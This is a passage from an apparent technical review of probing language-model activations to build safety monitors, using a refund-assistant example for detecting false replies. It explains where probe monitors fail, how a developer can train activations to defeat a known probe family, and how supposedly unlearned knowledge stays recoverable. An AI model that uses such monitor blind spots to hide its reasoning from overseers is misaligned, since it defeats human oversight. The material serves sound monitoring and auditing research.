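U_V(Y | X, Z) = sup over d in V of the average of u(y, d[x, z]),

where "sup" is the counterpart of "inf" for the highest value. Generalised V-information is the gain from seeing the signal:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X).

If the response is a probability distribution and the utility is the log of the probability given to the correct answer, the gain in utility is ordinary V-information. If the utility is accuracy, the gain is in percentage points. The choice of utility can decide whether information counts as usable. In the XOR example, linear probes gain zero bits but 25 percentage points of accuracy.

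Anwar and colleagues compare a receiver, which may benefit from the signal, with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that may lack some knowledge the receiver has. Suppose both answer 50% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly without the signal. With it, the receiver answers 80% correctly and the sentinel 62%.

Receiver's gain: 80 − 50 = 30 points

Sentinel's gain: 62 − 50 = 12 points

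Gap: 30 − 12 = 18 points

Normalised gap: 18 / 30 = 0.6

So the sentinel misses 60% of what the receiver gains from the signal. The calculation compares gains and ignores their starting levels. A weaker sentinel that rises from 30% to 70% gains 40 points, which makes the gap −10, although it still does worse than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues observed such negative gaps with a smaller model as sentinel. The normalised gap is also meaningful only if the receiver gains something. If the receiver gains one point, sampling error can give the ratio almost any value.

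Anwar and colleagues name several further limits. The result holds only for one sentinel and one audit question, and the same signal can show no gap on one question and a large gap on another. The auditor must be able to capture the signal, replay it to both agents and observe their responses without real-world harm. The audit misses effects that appear only after it ends.

The paper applies the measure to reasoning text and does not test its extension to activations. In that extension, the signal would be the activations at layer 20, the receiver the model's later layers, and the sentinel the monitor's probe family. Any language model can process reasoning text, but another network cannot process layer-20 activations directly, so the sentinel has to be a probe trained for the purpose. A logistic regression is far less capable than twenty layers of a language model, and a large gap might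 reflect only that weakness. Measuring the receiver without the signal also means replacing the activations during a run, which may disrupt more than the information in question. Even so, a large gap would be a useful warning that the model can use something the monitor misses.

### Whether the choice of family is arbitrary

V-information lets a team choose the family, and in the XOR example that choice determines whether the answer is zero bits or one. One may object that this gives the team too much freedom. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) argues that the research goal should determine the family. It borrows a warning from neuroscience about "decoding from the retina", where a powerful decoder could recognise objects from the retina's signals even though the retina itself does not recognise objects.

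This reply is enough for a certificate about a monitor, where the family is whatever the company will deploy. The objection still applies when someone claims that a property is easy to read in general, or that a result from one model would hold in an equivalent one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) addresses that case with a proof that narrows the choice of family.

They consider two models that give every possible next token the same score on every input. Each model multiplies its final activations h by an output matrix Λ to get these scores, so

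Λ₂h₂ = Λ₁h₁ for every input.

If Λ₂ has full rank, no two activation vectors give the same scores, so the equation can be solved for h₂. This gives h₂ = Mh₁, with the same matrix M for every input. Lee and Kondor prove that M is unique and invertible if both output matrices have full rank and the activations span the whole space. If the output layer also adds a constant to each score, the two models' final activations may also differ by a shift t, which makes the map affine, h₂ = Mh₁ + t.

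Since the models behave identically, Lee and Kondor argue, a property that is readable in one should be readable in the other. A suitable probe family is one that can produce the same scores after any invertible affine map. Linear probes meet this condition, but the family with one product term does not. Suppose the first model stores the bits a and b, and the second stores

u = a + b and v = a − b.

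In the first model, adding the product ab let the family extract the full bit. In the second, the corresponding product is uv = a² − b². A bit equals its own square, so uv = a − b = v, which the linear family already included. The family therefore extracts 1 bit from one model and 0 bits from the other, although the models are equivalent. Allowing squares as well makes the bit extractable from the second model, because a XOR b = 2u − u².

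Lee and Kondor's theorem generalises the example. They call a probe family shallow if its scores are all the weighted sums of some fixed, finite list of continuous functions. Any shallow family that is stable under every invertible affine map and contains more than the zero function consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds every square and every product of two activations.

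The theorem does not determine which degree to use, and that choice can still change the result from zero bits to one. In one of Lee and Kondor's tests, on a family of parity problems, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance for every N from 2 to 8, while probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995. The theorem also does not show that neural-network probes are unstable. A small network with a fixed number of hidden units can absorb an affine map into its first layer. It falls outside the theorem only because the sum of two such networks may need more units, so the family is not shallow in the required sense.

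Higher-degree probes need many more coefficients. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients and a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million. Lee and Kondor therefore also used a rank-1 probe, which multiplies two linear scores and adds a third, and needs only about 12,000 coefficients. They tested it on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using three small Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes for each of the two words, then combined the 60 scores.

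| Model | Linear combination (AUROC) | Full quadratic (AUROC) | Rank-1 quadratic (AUROC) | Rank-1 gain over linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia 160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia 410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The full quadratic probe includes the rank-1 probe as a special case but did worse because it overfitted. Lee and Kondor chose agreement because it depends on a product of two features. The gains therefore show how much worse a linear monitor does when a label has that form, but not how often safety labels have it. One of their safety labels, policy mismatch, has that form by definition. A mismatch occurs when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the label is an XOR of risk and refusal. On this label, the rank-1 probe reached 0.976 and the linear probe 0.906.

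The theoretical argument applies exactly only at the readout layer, where the output matrix multiplies the final activations. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may follow other symmetries, which could allow richer families. The refund probe reads layer 20 of 40, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explores a different explanation, that constraints in a network's architecture make information linearly readable. If that theory is right, linear probes will often succeed, but a linear probe's failure would still not be evidence that the information is absent.

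### What a null result rules out

A null result applies to at most one family of probes. Even for that family, a single probe's loss on fresh examples gives only a lower limit on V-information, but training loss can give an upper limit. Fitting selects the probe with the lowest loss on the training sample, so its loss there is no higher than that of the family's best probe, the one with the lowest expected loss, H_V(Y | X). By Hoeffding's inequality, the best probe's loss on a large sample is unlikely to be far above that expected value. Subtracting a margin from the training loss therefore gives a lower limit on H_V(Y | X), and hence an upper limit on V-information.

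Suppose the probabilities again stay between 0.01 and 0.99, and the labels are balanced. With 1,600 training transcripts, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.20 bits. But a logistic regression with several thousand weights fits that few examples almost perfectly, so its training loss is close to zero and the upper limit is no better than the 1 bit that the labels contain. With a million transcripts, the margin would be 0.01 bits. If the lowest training loss were then 0.97 bits, the company could certify that no probe in the family extracts more than 0.04 bits.

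*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a chosen property from activations, proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean activations. A loss is convex if its curve bends upwards, as log loss does.

One half of the proof extends the argument from the XOR example. A probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average score. For a linear probe, this is the score of the class mean. If all the class means coincide, every class has the same average score, and a probe that always outputs that score does at least as well as the original probe. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight in the right direction lowers the log loss below that of the best constant.

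The XOR case meets the condition even though a full bit of information is present. Contradictions occur at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and consistent replies at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both classes have mean (½, ½). A linear probe's 75% accuracy does not conflict with the theorem, because the error rate is not a convex loss.

The erasure method, also called LEACE, makes the class means equal. It rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions along which the activations vary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no label, it removes at most one direction. Among all affine edits that make the class means equal, it changes the activations least on average.

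This guarantee covers only linear readers. *LEACE* itself says that if a probe family cannot predict a property, this shows that the model cannot use the property only if the family is "expressive enough" relative to the model. A linear family is far less expressive than twenty layers of a language model. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that even a linear output layer can be enough to recover an erased property. In the XOR example, an output layer with four possible tokens can assign one token to each of the four combinations of a and b. Each score is linear, but picking the highest score is not, so the chosen token can reveal whether the reply contradicts the record. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, information cannot leak in this way through a downstream classifier with two outputs. But a classifier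 with more outputs can reveal almost the full bit, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, identify further weaknesses in an audit that trains a probe after erasure and checks for a score near chance. On the data used for the erasure, an optimally fitted logistic regression outputs a constant, so its AUROC is always exactly 0.5 and the audit is informative only on new data. Also, a linear score can still rank cases better than chance when the class means are equal. If three positive cases score 1, 1 and −2 and all negative cases score 0, both means are 0, but the positive case ranks higher in two thirds of the positive-negative pairs.

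A score near chance overall can also hide a subgroup in which a linear probe works well. In the XOR example, if the team looks only at customers whose record allows a refund, bit b alone determines whether the reply is a contradiction. The same is true among the other customers, with the answers reversed. He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings, vectors that a network computes from pictures. They erased one attribute with LEACE and looked for it among images that shared a second attribute. Across 85 pairs of attributes, information about the erased attribute still leaked through in all four networks. A safety team that certifies a null result should therefore also test separately within topics, languages or kinds of task.

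### Audits of unlearning

Null results matter especially in unlearning, the attempt to remove specific knowledge, such as private data or hazardous biology, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A model that has stopped answering questions about that knowledge may still contain it, so the developers of one method, RMU, also trained linear probes on the model's layers. The probes answered multiple-choice questions poorly, which suggested that the knowledge was gone.

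In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit with a different reader. At each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output layer to generate whole answers from the activations. They trained on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested on the other 20%. On three benchmarks, these decoders recovered material from models whose own outputs suggested successful unlearning. On hazardous biology, RMU had the best (lowest) multiple-choice score, with 31.2% correct against 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods, but it was substantially more vulnerable to the decoders.

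Their theory explains how a model's activations can contain sensitive information that its outputs don't reveal. Suppose the information shifts the activations along one direction, and the output layer responds to that shift by adding the same amount to every token's score. The output probabilities then stay the same, no matter how much information the activations hold. A fine-tuning test also suggests that information can remain in a model after it disappears from the outputs. On a set of news articles, three methods had reduced verbatim recall from a score of 56.3 to 0.3 or less, but recall returned to around 40 after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten material.

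Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also found residual information after unlearning, but they ranked RMU as the cleanest method. Their label was whether a passage belonged to the material to be forgotten. They trained one logistic regression on the original model's final layer and another on the unlearned model's, and penalised disagreement between the two. On Llama, the probes shared 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material, 0.08 bits after RMU, and 0.002 bits for a model retrained without the material. The two audits can both be right about RMU, since they used different readers and different labels. RMU may leave little information that a logistic regression can use to recognise a passage, but much more that a decoder can use to answer questions about it.

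Goel and colleagues' measure can only capture usable information, although they describe it in terms of mutual information. The text of a passage determines whether it belongs to the forgotten set, so even the retrained model's activations should hold the full bit. They also acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound. A high value is therefore enough to reject an unlearning method, but a value near zero cannot certify one, although they suggest it might. The measure is still useful as a warning. Across three families of models, it correlated at 0.45 to 0.71 with the success of two attacks that restore forgotten knowledge, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

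Other audits in 2026 reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested whether forgotten information could be restored using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. It found that most of the approximate methods had only suppressed the information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that a developer can also produce a null result on purpose. Its probe separates a text that the model has memorised from a paraphrase in the same style. After activations were edited to defeat that kind of probe, even a newly trained linear probe performed no better than chance in the middle layers of Mistral-7B. A developer who knows which family of probes the auditor will use can therefore train against it, so the auditor should keep some families undisclosed.

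A probe that succeeds after unlearning can also mislead. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested several methods for making image classifiers forget one class of pictures. After four of the methods, the classifier's own accuracy on that class was at most 0.02%, but a linear probe still identified 70% to 83% of its pictures. The same probe identified 45.1% in a model retrained without the class, because features learned from other pictures were enough for a probe given the right labels. Only the difference, 25 to 38 percentage points, is evidence that the unlearned models retained something.

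## Control tasks, random models and conditional probing as baselines

Most probing scores need a baseline, such as the probe's 45.1% on the image classifier retrained without one class of pictures. Activations preserve nearly everything in the input, so a flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn to work out a property the model never computed.

A refund probe that detects contradictions itself still catches false replies, so this hardly matters for presence or extraction. It matters when a team concludes that the model detected the contradictions, or that activations are worth reading at all. If the probe detects them using only information about the transcript's words, the company could run a classifier on the words instead.

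### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe takes the activations for one word and picks one of 45 tags, such as "adjective" or "singular noun". The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that process each word in the context of its sentence.

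To build the control task, they took every distinct word in the corpus and drew a tag for it at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags. Every occurrence of the word then carried that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" drew "adjective", it counted as an adjective throughout the training and test sets. Knowledge of grammar is useless here. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word from the activations and remembering its tag, and it has to guess for words that were not in the training set. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracted:

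selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The wide network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorising. Narrowing it to 10 units removes much of that capacity and lowers accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular remedy at the time, but it left selectivity at 4.1. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the wide network did better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Hewitt and Liang concluded that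 a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the representation it is given.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can identify words more easily there, and a word's identity is usually enough to predict its tag. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer for that reason, and not because the layer encodes grammar better.

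### Whether a probe can learn the task "by itself"

Pimentel and colleagues, who equate probing with estimating mutual information, called the choice between the activations encoding a property and the probe learning it a "false dichotomy". They also objected that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising a great deal. They added that the control task gives every word a single tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb.

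Their alternative keeps the real labels and changes the input. A control function c reduces the activations R to something simpler, such as the identity of the word without its sentence. With T for the tag, the gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

In practice, the log losses of the best probes serve as estimates of the two entropies. For tagging, with fastText vectors as the control, BERT showed a gain in only five of eleven languages, the largest being 0.27 bits in Korean. Most of the information a probe needs for tagging is in the word alone. For dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical role in its sentence, BERT beat the control in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the labels' entropy.

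Pimentel and colleagues also tried a control that starts from an arbitrary vector for each word. On tagging, BERT gained 0.22 to 0.99 bits over this control across all eleven languages. This control and the fastText control both identify the word, so in theory they carry the same information about its tag. Yet in Turkish the measured gain was −0.13 bits against fastText and +0.52 against the arbitrary vectors. This is likely because fastText learns its vectors from a large body of text, so they help with words missing from the probe's training data. The measured gain is therefore a difference in usable information and depends on the form of the control.

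Zhu and Rudzicz defended the original distinction in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020). They split a probe's log loss into H(T) − I(T; R) + D, where D is the extra loss from the probe's own errors. The loss can be low because the activations are informative, which makes I(T; R) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes D small. Pimentel and colleagues are still right about presence, because a small D cannot create information. But if a team compares two layers, the layer with the lower loss may simply have the smaller D.

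Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity and gain are nearly the same criterion. If both are measured with log loss and the randomisation is perfect, their errors as estimates of I(T; R) differ only by constants. The proof assumes that control labels are independent of the activations, but Hewitt and Liang's labels cannot be independent, since probes predicted more than 90% of them correctly. It also assumes that the control function leaves no information about the tag, but word vectors leave most of it. The experiment is also unconvincing. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and log loss within one criterion gave similar correlations. All of these correlations are weak, so a team could easily choose a different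 probe under each criterion.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) questioned whether a control task isolates the probe's contribution. They compared two ordinary probes with a method in which GPT-2 itself does the classifying. For tagging, they placed 200 artificial tokens before the sentence and trained them to steer GPT-2 towards the right tag. They then repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

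| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

For all three methods, accuracy on the random tags was lower when the model's weights were random than when they were trained. Trained activations therefore also help the probe memorise, so subtracting the control score removes some of the model's contribution along with the probe's.

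The two baselines also rank the methods in opposite orders. The prefix has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, but its accuracy on the random model is barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the prefix learns little on its own. This interpretation is uncertain because the prefix works through GPT-2's layers and, as they acknowledge, random layers may prevent it from learning anything.

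### Models with random weights

A random-weight baseline changes only the model's weights, keeping the architecture, inputs, labels and probe the same. It measures how much of a probe's score is due to the model's training. That share can be surprisingly small, because a random network still passes on its input and mixes each word with its neighbours. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's two contextual layers with untrained ones, a linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% on the trained second layer. Selectivity was lower for the untrained network (20.6, against 31.4) because words were easier to identify in it. Hewitt and Liang also cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained networks did clearly better than untrained ones when the probe had fewer training examples.

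*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "decodable" if a linear probe can extract it from a trained model, and "emergent" only if the probe also does better on the trained model than on a random one with the same architecture.

Recent models show a clearer gap between trained and random versions than ELMo did. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in the raw dimensions of three language models. The average score was between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 in random copies (chance is 0.50). The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors, which survive random layers.

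One randomly initialised copy of a network is not enough for a baseline, because scores vary between copies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks trained on recordings of brain activity and found that scores from two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. A lead of 0.02 over a single random copy is therefore weak evidence.

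*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper proposes a formal hypothesis test in which researchers run their whole analysis on many randomised networks and count how often these do at least as well as the trained one. If the trained network beats all 99 randomised networks, the p-value is (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01.

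The paper also suggests randomising single blocks of layers, or using partly trained versions of the model, since each tests a different explanation. For a safety probe, a partly trained version is often the most useful comparison. The refund company could run its transcripts through a version of the model saved before any training on refund requests. If a probe on that version also scores 0.95, the refund training did not produce what the probe detects. The probe may be detecting something that any competent reader of the transcript would notice.

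### What the activations add to the text

A monitor can usually read the conversation, so a safety team also needs to know whether a probe beats a classifier on the text. The usual baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, with less weight for words that occur in most documents (TF-IDF). In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that identified which of ten emotions a text described was right in 63.6% of cases. Its lead was 53 points over probes trained on shuffled labels (10.6%), but only nine over a classifier using word counts alone (54.6%).

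For some safety labels, the probe's lead over the baseline is even smaller. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A baseline using word counts from the responses came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe on Gemma, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. Lee and Kondor found that word counts reached 0.904 for toxicity. For sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" reverses the meaning of one of its words, they reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe.

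*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both always guessing the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt before it counts as evidence of information internal to the model. The size of the probe's lead depends on how much effort went into the baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried predicting an "unsafe prompt" label from four kinds of text input: single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, short character sequences, and prompt length alone. It used the best, character sequences, as its baseline.

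The baseline should also be trained on the same data as the probe. Lee and Kondor's toxicity baseline fell from 0.904 to 0.836 when they reduced its labels from about 5,000 to 500.

A probe and its text baseline should also cover the same part of the conversation. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model for its decision whether to intervene. Its probes beat a classifier using word counts from the prompt only modestly before the model had reasoned, but substantially afterwards. By then the text included the reasoning, so a classifier limited to the prompt is too weak a baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by giving its baseline the text up to the exact character where it takes the activations. It also replaces word counts with embeddings from a strong Gemini model. Even so, it claims only that its probes beat those embeddings, not that the text lacks the information.

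Subtracting the baseline's score can also hide information that the baseline lacks. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt imagines baseline word vectors that give the right tag for 75% of the words in a sentence. A second set of vectors gives the right tag only for the remaining 25%, the words with an unusual tag. Subtracting the baseline's score from the second set's gives −50 points. Yet a probe that reads both sets gets every word right, so the second set adds 25 points to the baseline.

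Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this into a method. They train one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B together with the activations X:

gain = performance on [B; X] − performance on [B; 0].

The 0 is a placeholder that keeps the two inputs the same length. With log loss, the gain estimates conditional V-information,

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X).

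For the refund assistant, let B be the score of a text classifier. In 80% of transcripts, the classifier can tell from the wording whether the reply is false, and B is 1 for a false reply and −1 for an honest one. In the other 20%, the classifier cannot interpret the record, and B is 0. Half the replies in each group are false. As k grows, the loss of a logistic regression with the score kB approaches 0 in the first group and stays at 1 bit in the second. The text alone therefore leaves an average of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits of uncertainty per reply. The table shows how much three kinds of activations would add.

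| The activations mark contradictions in | Loss, text alone | Loss, activations alone | Loss, both | Difference by subtraction | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 20% that the text classifier cannot judge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Only the 80% that it can judge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| All transcripts | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Subtraction gives the wrong answer in the first row, where a probe that scores poorly on its own would remove all the uncertainty left by the baseline. In the second row, a probe on the activations has an AUROC of 0.98 but adds nothing to the baseline.

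Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the puzzle of ELMo's two layers, with the input vectors as the baseline. Under subtraction, the first layer held 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the baseline, and the second layer held 0.16 bits more. Under conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the gap between the layers came from information that the input vectors already supplied. The first layer still scores slightly higher, so conditional probing does not confirm the reversal that selectivity suggested.

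A conditional gain depends on the text classifier used as the baseline. For a classifier with unlimited computation, the activations of a fixed model add nothing to the full text that produced them, so any gain reflects the limits of the baseline. A positive gain also does not show that the activations alone carry information about the label. Suppose the text classifier's score rises whenever a customer sounds angry. Activations that encode only anger would let the joint probe correct for this, even if anger were unrelated to whether replies are false.

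Joint classifiers often help in practice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined its probes with monitors based on language models, and many of the combinations outperformed both components. But one combination, with a small prompted model, did much worse than the probe alone, so a team should measure the gain on fresh examples rather than assume that extra inputs are harmless.

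### A control for a safety label

Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words occur in the training and test sets, but transcripts rarely repeat. If the refund team gave each of its 2,000 transcripts a random label, nothing a probe memorised from the 1,600 training transcripts would help it on the 400 test transcripts. Even a huge probe would score an AUROC of about 0.5, so "selectivity" would just be the AUROC on the real labels minus 0.5.

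*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a control of this sort for small networks trained on sequences of symbols, in which each sequence's labels were reassigned to another sequence. On a task with two equally common answers, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the original labels reached nearly 100%. A wide gap was guaranteed, because a probe could learn nothing from the reassigned labels that applied to new sequences.

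Shuffled labels can still expose mistakes in the procedure, such as duplicates shared between the training and test sets, but a team should shuffle many times. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) studied agents that had promised to cooperate. Its probe separated agents that planned to break the promise from agents that meant to keep it but had their move randomly reversed by the game. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, compared with 0.76 for a classifier on the prompt's fields and 0.65 for one on the messages. With shuffled labels it was 0.39, which the paper describes as chance. Only 25 of the 1,261 cases were intended cooperation, so the AUROC of random scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, which puts 0.39 almost two standard deviations below 0.5. The text baselines are more informative here, but they don't rule out that the probe simply read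 the agent's choice, since the activations came from the token at which the agent chose its move.

A useful control needs something that recurs in both the training and test sets and that a probe could use instead of the intended property. In the refund data, it might be the product, the length of the conversation or the template of the customer's message. Suppose there are 200 products with ten transcripts each. The team tosses a coin for each product, gives all ten of its transcripts the resulting label, and puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. A probe can then succeed by recognising products and memorising their labels, as Hewitt and Liang's probes did with words.

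This control measures how easily a probe can exploit the product, but not how much that would help on the real task. For that, the team should shuffle the real labels among the transcripts for each product, separately in the training and test sets. Each product then keeps its share of false replies, but no other feature predicts which replies are false. Suppose that there are only two products, equally common, and that 90% of replies about one and 10% of replies about the other are false. A probe that recognises nothing but the product reaches an AUROC of 0.90:

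0.9 × 0.9 + ½ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90.

The refund probe's 0.95 would then exceed its control by just 0.05.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both designs. They had a model reason in writing about a question, then copied the activations from each token of the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained a probe to predict from the copied activations whether that answer would be correct. They kept all tokens from one question in the same part of the data, so the probe could not benefit from memorising questions. But it could still score well by recognising a token's position, because the same positions recur across questions and activations from earlier positions produce correct answers more often.

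The origin control gives all activations at a position the same random label, while preserving the overall success rate. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The table shows averages over 25 reasoning tasks.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
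| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position control (before rounding) | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control scores well above 0.5, so it is learnable, as it should be. The within-position control shows that differences in success rate between positions explain only a small part of the real score. The averages hide one failure, on a set of questions about causation, where Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.524 and a within-position selectivity of 0.042, which is less than the variation between parts of the data.

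Selectivity does not separate the genuine part of a score from the spurious part, because a probe trained on real labels may use position more or less than the control probe does. The refund team could check directly by calculating the AUROC only over pairs of transcripts about the same product, where a probe that recognises only products scores 0.5.

### What a passed control licenses

Suppose the refund probe has an AUROC of 0.93 within products, and activations add 0.2 bits to the company's text classifier on fresh transcripts. The company can then certify that the mix of products does not explain the probe's success, and that activations from layer 20 help this classifier on transcripts like those in the test. Both statements strengthen the claim of extraction. The certificate should name the control, the text classifier and the probe family, because changing any of them could change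 the result.

The company cannot certify that the probe detects deception, because each control rules out only one alternative explanation that somebody thought of. Mehrafarin and Konstas ruled out position as an explanation, but their probe might still, for example, recognise tokens at which the reasoning has just stated the answer. If the refund team had collected its false replies in one month and its honest replies in another, a probe could pass the product control by detecting a change in the company's standard greeting between those months.

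Passing a control doesn't support the claim that the network uses the information a probe finds. Hewitt defends conditional probing as a measure of what a network makes easier to predict, and explicitly sets aside whether the network uses that information. Passing also doesn't establish that the probe will predict well on new transcripts, because the control and the real task share the same test transcripts.

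A monitor can be useful even if its probe fails a control. If the probe adds nothing to the text classifier, the company has no evidence that the activations reveal more than the text does. But the probe may still catch the same false replies, and if the text classifier is a second language model, the probe will use a small fraction of the compute.

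## Minimum description length as a measure of the effort a probe needs

Hewitt and Liang had to shrink their probe before its accuracy clearly separated real word tags from random ones. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the large probe but scored it by codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Codelength depends on how well the probe finally predicts the labels and on the effort needed to reach that performance, which can be a large probe or many labelled examples.

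### Sending labels from Alice to Bob

Alice has the activations and labels of n examples. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The transmission is hypothetical, but it determines what counts toward the description length.

If Alice makes no use of the activations and gives each of the K possible labels a code of equal length, she needs

L_uniform = n log₂ K.

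For the refund team's 1,600 training transcripts, with two possible labels, this uniform code takes 1,600 bits.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob both have the same trained probe. Alice can then use short codes for labels to which the probe gives a high probability, and long codes for the rest. The best code for a label with probability p has −log₂ p bits, so the total is

L_data = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

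This is the probe's log loss, added up instead of averaged. At 0.40 bits per label, 1,600 labels take 640 bits.

The comparison so far is unfair because it leaves out the probe, which Bob does not have. A probe that has memorised all 1,600 labels makes the data code almost zero bits long, but Alice would first have to send Bob the probe, with the labels stored in its weights. The codelength must therefore account for the probe too, and Voita and Titov use two methods to do this.

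The variational code counts the weights directly. The simplest version would send every weight at a fixed precision. With 4,097 weights of 16 bits each, that takes 65,552 bits, about 41 times the length of the uniform code. Most of this precision is wasted, because the data hardly constrain many of the weights. The variational code instead describes the weights by a probability distribution β and compares it with a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand:

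L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + the total log loss, averaged over weights drawn from β.

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. A weight whose distribution is the same as in α adds no bits. If α is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 2.8 bits. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight more precise only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe's description. The version that Voita and Titov used also removes unneeded units from the probe, which let them inspect the size of the remaining probe.

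With the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends Bob the probe's weights. They first agree on the type of probe, the random seed and the training method, and then proceed as follows.

1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into blocks of growing size. Voita and Titov ended the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total with each further block.
2. Count log₂ K bits for each label in the first block.
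3. Train a new probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Add the probe's total log loss on the next block, in bits.
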